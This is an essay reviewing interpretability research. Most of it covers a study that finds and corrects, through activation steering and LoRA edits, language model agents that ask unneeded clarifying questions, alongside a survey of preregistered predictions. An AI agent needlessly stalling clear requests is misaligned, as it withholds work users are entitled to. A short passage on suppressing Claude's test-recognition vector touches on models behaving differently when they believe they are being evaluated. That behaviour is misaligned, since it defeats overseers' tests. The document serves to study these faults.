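In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) found more consistent results with vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. At 109 settings fixed before the final test, the vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Controls matched for length, controls with shuffled labels and controls matched for off-target divergence all had average effects near zero.

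The average for shuffled labels can hide large effects, because shuffled vectors point towards the original about as often as away from it, and effects in opposite directions can cancel. Raj also compared each vector with the top of the range for its controls, but he treats that comparison as descriptive because he had only 20 controls of each kind per setting.

His results also show why discarding garbled text is a weak check for damage. He chose settings that kept scores on three general benchmarks within 3 percentage points of their original values, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by an average of 10 points at these settings, although most individual declines were within the margin of error.

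A sign-randomized control would not have worked for the contrast vectors in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, because each came from a single pair of prompts and reversing one difference only reverses the vector. Vectors averaged over several pairs, like the two based on Hua and colleagues' prompts, could have such a control if Anthropic reported the cosines. Matching off-target divergence would also show whether the random features had disturbed Claude as much as the chosen vectors did. To find out whether suppressing a vector removes caution as well as test recognition, Anthropic would still need to suppress it on tasks that Claude believes are real, just as Luo and colleagues needed users who were right.

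## Unnecessary questions from language model agents: a test with predictions fixed in advance

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied a simpler fault in language model agents, which carry out tasks by choosing actions. An agent with this fault asks the user which item they mean when only one item fits the request. Every test case has a correct answer, whereas in the experiments on test recognition nobody knew how Claude would have behaved if it had taken every scenario to be real. The researchers traced the fault to a direction in the activations of five models and tried several ways to correct it. As they moved to new models, they wrote down which fixes should succeed before they saw the results.

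### Ruling out causes outside the network

The researchers first considered a different fault. In 45 to 67 per cent of episodes, across three models, the agent asked a reasonable question, received the answer and then asked again instead of acting. Before looking inside the models, the researchers checked the scaffold, the ordinary software that assembles each prompt and carries out the replies. At the second step, the prompt left out the agent's own question. When they put it back, the repeated questions disappeared in both models they retested, Qwen2.5-3B and gemma-2-2b.

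If Zavattari and colleagues had started with the activations, they might have found a direction that predicts repeated questions, and a fix based on it might have worked even though the network didn't need fixing. Editing the weights could have done harm by teaching the model never to ask twice, even when the first answer leaves some doubt. They therefore suggest changing the scaffold first, because that change is the easiest to make and undo, then trying an instruction in the prompt, then steering, and finally editing the weights.

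Errors in the test software can mislead in a similar way. At one stage, the program that ran the agents didn't stop when a model had finished its turn, so the word "user" was added to the name of the chosen item. This made the unedited models look worse than they were and every edit look better. The researchers noticed because an unedited model did worse in the evaluation than it had during data collection. After that, they routinely made this comparison before reading the results of any edit. Another error left an attention weight in OLMo-3 unfilled, so different prompts produced identical activations, and any probe trained on them would have been meaningless.

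### Paired scenarios and an automatic overseer

The scenarios come in pairs, and each has a one-line request and a workspace with three items. In an invented example, the request is "Open the red folder". The agent should open the folder if only one is red, and ask which one is meant if two are. The request is the same in both scenarios and comes before the information that distinguishes them, so the activations at its last token are identical. If a probe could tell the scenarios apart at that token, there would be a bug in the software.

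A program called the overseer checks each reply against a fixed rule. If the agent asks about a clear request or acts on an ambiguous one, the overseer intervenes and supplies the correct reply. These interventions provide labels for the probes and training data for the edits.

For the evaluations, a second overseer imitates a supervisor with limited attention. It starts with a trust of 0.5 and watches each episode with a probability of one minus its trust. An intervention resets trust to zero, and each watched episode without a fault raises it by 0.1, up to 0.95. The cost of supervision is:

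*burden = (episodes watched + 2 × interventions) ÷ total episodes*

In one run with Phi-4, the overseer watched 61 of 200 episodes and intervened in 10, so the burden was 81 ÷ 200, or about 0.41.

Because the same rule labelled the data and graded the fixes, the researchers had people check it. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On 60 episodes, an independent annotator's kappa with the overseer was 0.90. On another 60, which the annotator judged without knowing which came from steered agents, it was 0.79, rising to 0.92 after the researchers corrected three mistyped answers. Steering reduced the need to intervene by 81 per cent by the annotator's count and 87 per cent by the overseer's. The first author agreed with the overseer more closely than the annotator did, but in one of the two studies he could see episode names that encoded the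 right answer.

The grading was more independent than for the hallucination probes because the correct reply follows from the scenario and people confirmed the verdicts on a blind sample. But nobody validated the burden, which depends partly on chance. When an external audit reran the simulated overseer 1,000 times on one set of results, the reduction in burden ranged from 45 to 95 per cent. The rule also counts any question about an ambiguous request as correct, even if it offers the user an option that makes no sense.

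Only 5 of the 13 model families were eligible. The method trains a probe to distinguish asking from acting, so it needs a model that asks about some clear requests and acts on others. Of the eight excluded families, three asked about every clear request, two almost never asked even when the request was ambiguous, and three broke the required format too often. The findings may not apply to models that always ask, because the cause of their unnecessary questions could be different.

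### A direction that controls the decision

Zavattari and colleagues trained probes to predict from the activations whether a model would ask or act. The best probes in every family scored at least 0.997, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers gave this result little weight, because a classifier that used only the words of the prompt and facts about the items scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on Qwen.

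They then changed the activations along the probe's direction. The method resembles subspace patching, except that it sets the projection to a fixed target instead of a value copied from another run.

Suppose the average projection is 6 when a model asks unnecessarily and 2 when it acts. The milder version sets the projection to 2, and the stronger version sets it to −2, which doubles the average change. The table shows the share of unnecessary questions that turned into actions in held-out scenarios.

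| Model | Layer (depth) | Milder change | Stronger change | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28 of 36 (78%) | 20% | 97% | 0 of 74 |
| gemma-2-2b | 21 of 26 (81%) | 12% | 83% | 0 of 76 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 21 of 32 (66%) | 20% | 72% | 0 of 79 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 22 of 40 (55%) | 16% | 95% | 0 of 81 |
| Phi-4 | 22 of 40 (55%) | 75% | 100% | 0 of 24 |

At other layers, random directions changed at most one decision. The researchers chose the layer and strength on training data and tested that choice once, so the result was not inflated by picking the best of many attempts. For OLMo-3, choosing the layer with the best test result would have raised the figure from 72 to 80 per cent. The changed decisions were also sensible. When Qwen wrote full replies under the stronger change, it acted on the correct item 95 per cent of the time, and gemma did so in all 65 episodes in which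 its decision changed.

The random control is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers ran it only with the milder recipe, so its result of zero should be compared with that recipe's 12 to 75 per cent. The averages for asking and acting are also almost the same along a random direction, so the recipe hardly moved the activations. The researchers didn't record how far each intervention moved them, and an equally large random push might have changed some decisions. The results by layer are better evidence that general disturbance doesn't explain the effect. In Qwen, the same procedure changed no decisions at layers 12 and 20 but 23 per cent at layer 24.

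A more demanding control used a "style" direction, the difference between a model's activations when it is instructed always to ask and when it is instructed never to ask. With the milder change, the style direction turned 5 of Qwen's 74 questions into actions, compared with 15 for the decision direction. In gemma, the style direction changed all 76 decisions and the decision direction only 9. The decision direction therefore influences both models, but in gemma it isn't the most effective direction, and it overlaps considerably with a general tendency to ask or not.

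The difference between the two strengths also matters for the claim about normal use, as it did for the function vectors that Shih and colleagues studied. The milder change is about as large as the natural difference between asking and acting, and in four families it left at least 80 per cent of the questions in place. The stronger change is twice as large. This is far less extreme than the enlarged function vectors, but it may still do more than the direction does in ordinary runs.

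### A correct belief with no effect on the decision

Zavattari and colleagues tested whether models ask unnecessary questions because they mistake clear requests for ambiguous ones. They trained a second probe to predict whether a request was ambiguous, and they call its score the model's belief. Negative scores mean "unambiguous". In Qwen, the average score was −2.65 when the model acted and −2.22 when it asked unnecessarily, so the activations represented the request as clear in both cases. OLMo-3, Nemo and gemma showed the same pattern.

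The researchers then shifted the belief both ways in Qwen and gemma. Pushing it towards "unambiguous" removed at most 1 of 74 unnecessary questions in Qwen and none of 76 in gemma. Pushing it towards "ambiguous" in episodes where the models had acted produced no questions in 13 attempts with Qwen and one in 12 with gemma. With so few attempts, the true rates could be as high as 23 per cent for Qwen and 35 per cent for gemma. The belief direction was nearly at right angles to the decision direction in every family tested.

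They conclude that these models detect when a request is clear but do not use this when deciding whether to ask. The intervention shows only that the direction found by the probe has little effect, and the models could read ambiguity from another part of the activations. But their behaviour also supports the broader conclusion. The four families asked questions in response to 84 to 90 per cent of clear requests, so ambiguity can't have had much influence on whether they asked.

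If the diagnosis is right, training these models to detect ambiguity better would improve a part that already works. Phi-4 may be different. It asked about only 36 per cent of clear requests, and its average belief score was −12 when it asked and −41 when it acted, so its questions seem to reflect uncertainty. Better detection might help Phi-4, but nobody has tested this, and one model family is not enough to establish a second type of over-asking.

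Other researchers have found similar gaps between what activations contain and what a model does. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) counts a tool as necessary if the model fails at least once in ten attempts without it. In arithmetic, four models made the wrong choice about using a calculator in 26.5 to 54.0 per cent of cases. Probes could often read both whether the model needed the tool and whether it would call it, but the probes' directions for the two were almost unrelated near the point of decision. This evidence is correlational, whereas the study of unnecessary questions also changed the belief. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports the opposite fault, in which models recognise an ambiguous question when asked to classify it but rarely ask for clarification when answering it.

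### Steering, with a probe to decide when

The first fix doesn't change the model's weights. It steers the activation at a single token along the decision direction, and only when the belief probe reads "unambiguous" and the decision probe predicts a question. The fix therefore depends on a belief that doesn't seem to affect the model's own decision. The table shows how often the overseer had to intervene in 200 new episodes with Qwen, in three separate runs.

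| Run | No fix | Steering with probes | Prompt instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 9 | 80 |
| 2 | 65 | 0 | 66 |
| 3 | 72 | 2 | 82 |

Including the episodes nobody watched, steering reduced failures from 86–95 to 16–24. The agent asked only two to four fewer legitimate questions out of about 93. But each time it failed to ask one, it acted on an ambiguous request and could have chosen the wrong item. The burden weights this error no more heavily than an unnecessary question, although it is more serious.

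The instruction not to ask unnecessary questions made the problem slightly worse in every run. Steering did better than this simple alternative, so it meets part of the practical standard of Orgad and colleagues. The comparison is a limited test of prompting, though, because it used only one wording.

In gemma, the same probes controlled steering in both directions, and the style direction reduced the burden by 89 per cent while the decision direction reduced it by 63 per cent. Successful steering in gemma is therefore weak evidence that the decision direction was the specific fault. Zavattari and colleagues conclude that the probes make steering precise by leaving legitimate questions alone, and that the best steering direction varies by model.

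They also checked whether a sparse autoencoder could separate the two directions in gemma. Ten features predicted the decision as well as the original probe had, but changing them turned only 7 of 78 questions into actions. Changing the features linked to the decision but not to style turned none into actions, although some had labels that fit the diagnosis well, such as "user choices" and "unclear or undetermined". The researchers tried only the milder change, which had also had little effect when applied to the full decision direction.

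### Building the correction into the weights

Steering requires someone to run the probes whenever the agent is in use. To make the correction permanent, the researchers used LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. They trained one version that could change only a band of layers around where steering had worked, and another that could change every layer, which amounts to ordinary imitation training on the overseer's corrections. Both versions were trained on the same corrections, plus the model's own good replies to help it keep asking legitimate questions.

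The researchers set four conditions for success beforehand. An edit had to halve both the interventions and the burden. It could lose at most 10 of about 100 legitimate questions and at most 5 points on a 50-item test of general abilities. Each model went through the whole process three times, from collecting data to evaluation, except gemma, which went through it once.

| Model | Edit confined to the band | Imitation training, all layers |
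|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Passed 3 of 3 | Failed 3 of 3, 11 to 14 legitimate questions lost |
| gemma-2-2b | Failed, never asked | Passed, 11 more legitimate questions |
| OLMo-3-7B | Failed 3 of 3, 12 to 15 lost | Passed 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Failed 3 of 3, 51 to 92 lost | Passed 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | Passed 1 of 3 | Passed 3 of 3 |

The confined edit was a stable success only on Qwen, where it cut the burden by 84 to 86 per cent. Imitation training reduced the burden by about as much but removed too many legitimate questions. In 9 to 15 of 100 episodes, it also made Qwen ask again after receiving an answer. Repairing the scaffold had previously eliminated this fault. The repair was still in place, so the fault now came from the weights, and the earlier diagnosis no longer explained it.

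In gemma, OLMo-3 and Nemo, imitation training did better. The confined edit made gemma act on every request, clear or ambiguous, apparently because learning when to apply a correction takes more capacity than learning the correction. In an experiment with wider bands, the edit couldn't learn the corrections at all with three layers, and with 8 to 12 it learned never to ask. It needed 18 of the 26 layers to learn to act on clear requests while still asking about ambiguous ones. In Qwen, 8 of 36 layers were enough.

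The direction had changed decisions in all five model families, yet a lasting edit near it worked reliably in only one. This doesn't refute the claim that the direction can control the decision, because probes determined when to steer, whereas the edited model had to learn that condition during training. A temporary intervention can work in a place that is poorly suited to a permanent change, much as tracing a fact didn't show where to edit it. The edit's success in Qwen may not be due to its location, because confining the edit also reduced the number of trained parameters from 15 million to 3.3 million. Training an equally wide band of layers at another depth would separate the effect of location from that of size.

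### Two rules and a decision to stop

The researchers had a possible explanation for the different results in Qwen and gemma. The decision and style directions had a cosine of 0.52 in gemma, so a confined edit might be unable to change one without the other. In Qwen the cosine was only 0.12. They turned this into a rule that a confined edit should succeed when the cosine is low. OLMo-3 had the lowest cosine, 0.07, so they predicted that the confined edit would pass and that imitation training would lose too many legitimate questions. Instead, the confined edit failed in all three runs, and imitation training kept enough legitimate questions in all three.

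The researchers then noticed that the direction had its strongest effect near the middle of the network in OLMo-3, at 53 per cent of its depth by their original measurement, compared with about 80 per cent in Qwen and gemma. Later layers might be able to counteract an edit made that early. Their revised rule therefore predicted that confined edits in the middle of the network would remove legitimate questions. They recorded that they had devised this rule after seeing the result, and kept the original alongside it for the next two models. They planned to use the outcome to choose between the rules if the two disagreed, and to stop looking for a rule if both made the same wrong prediction.

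Both rules correctly predicted that the confined edit would fail in Nemo, so that result did not favour either. For Phi-4, the original rule predicted that the edit would pass, and the revised rule predicted that it would lose too many questions. In the first run, the edit lost only 9 questions, which was within the limit, but it reduced the burden by 28 per cent instead of the required 50, so both rules were wrong. The plan had not covered the case where the rules disagreed and neither was right, but Zavattari and colleagues followed its intention by not fitting a third rule.

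Later runs made this second refutation less clear. One lost 11 legitimate questions, as the revised rule had predicted, and another passed every condition, as the original rule had predicted. The case against the cosine rule is still strong because OLMo-3's results contradicted it three times, but the case against the revised rule depends on one model whose result varied between runs.

Stopping was still sensible, because with five models it is easy to find a rule by accident. Suppose someone looks for a measurement that puts Qwen, the only stable success, highest or lowest of the five. A meaningless measurement has a 2 in 5 chance of doing so. If they try five independent meaningless measurements, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent.

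Lee and colleagues consider prediction the strongest test of an interpretation. By that standard, their finding that a direction controls the decision did well in one new model family after another, but their theory of where to edit did badly. Because they had written down their predictions, the theory's failure was hard to explain away. They kept the predictions in private notes, however, so outsiders can't verify when they were written, and the researchers don't call this preregistration. For two models, they wrote the predictions minutes after training had begun, but before any evaluation.

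These results come from a small artificial setting with one-line requests, three items and a simulated supervisor. The researchers have not shown that the results hold for agents doing ordinary work, and there seems to be no independent replication. Someone could also write a request that makes the belief probe give a wrong reading, and steering would then push the agent to act when it should ask.

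### Preregistration in other interpretability studies

Preregistration means recording hypotheses, methods and thresholds before seeing the data, preferably where others can check the date. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) committed its predictions to version control and published the record. If a measurement proved invalid, the prediction was counted as unscoreable rather than as a success or a failure.

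One framework goes further and makes advance prediction a stage of every causal claim. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (2026), calls it Predict-Intervene-Validate:

1. Derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it before generating the test data, and test it on new models.
2. Intervene on the mechanism with controls and at several strengths.
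3. Keep all the settings fixed and check whether the claim holds under different conditions.

Bugaud tried this on simple recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The hypothesis was about dimensions of their activity that stay the same whatever the input. Predictions on 300 new networks scored 0.97 on the same scale as the probes above, and 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds. Samples this large are possible because small networks take little compute to train. The rules about confined edits were tested on only three new language models.

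Preregistered fixes have not worked well in language models either. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) examines why reasoning models read words such as "some" and "or" too literally. It tested four registered remedies, including adding a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning and fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers, and none met its threshold. *Not One Belief* (2026) registered the hypothesis that a probe would predict a model's answers after misleading persuasion better than the model's stated confidence did. The probe's advantage was only 0.06, with an interval that included zero, and a second registered hypothesis also failed. The paper therefore labels almost all its other findings exploratory.

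Written predictions can also expose a control that doesn't behave as expected. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used function vectors on 12 tasks. Capitalizing a word and giving its first letter were meant to be negative controls, with expected scores of at most 0.05 and 0.20. The actual scores were 0.473 and 0.632. Without the earlier predictions, the researchers could easily have presented both as further successes of the method. In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a sparse autoencoder study, the registered test gave the opposite of what the researchers had set out to show. Of the 14 predictions in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), 7 held, 4 failed and 3 had mixed results.

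*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that setting a numerical threshold in advance stops researchers from quietly replacing a failed claim with a weaker one. Doing so doesn't ensure that the threshold or the method is a good choice. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found both partly right, but the first two had used methods that made their results impossible to compare. Registering each analysis separately would not have solved this problem.

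The choice of measurement mattered even in a carefully preregistered ablation study. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) examined Command A+, a model that sends each token to 8 of 128 sub-networks called experts. Before removing any experts, they named six groups of 16 that seemed to serve mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese or Spanish. Removing a group had to harm performance on its own subject more than removing random experts did, and at least three times as much as it harmed performance on any other subject.

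The Arabic, Spanish and mathematics groups passed this registered rule. Only Arabic passed a stricter version that allowed for statistical uncertainty, on which Salomone and colleagues base their main conclusion. The mathematics group had looked specific to mathematics when they measured the probability of correct solutions, but removing it also lowered accuracy on general reasoning questions. Spanish originally passed the registered rule by only 0.002, in a compressed copy of the model, and failed it by 0.015 in the uncompressed model.
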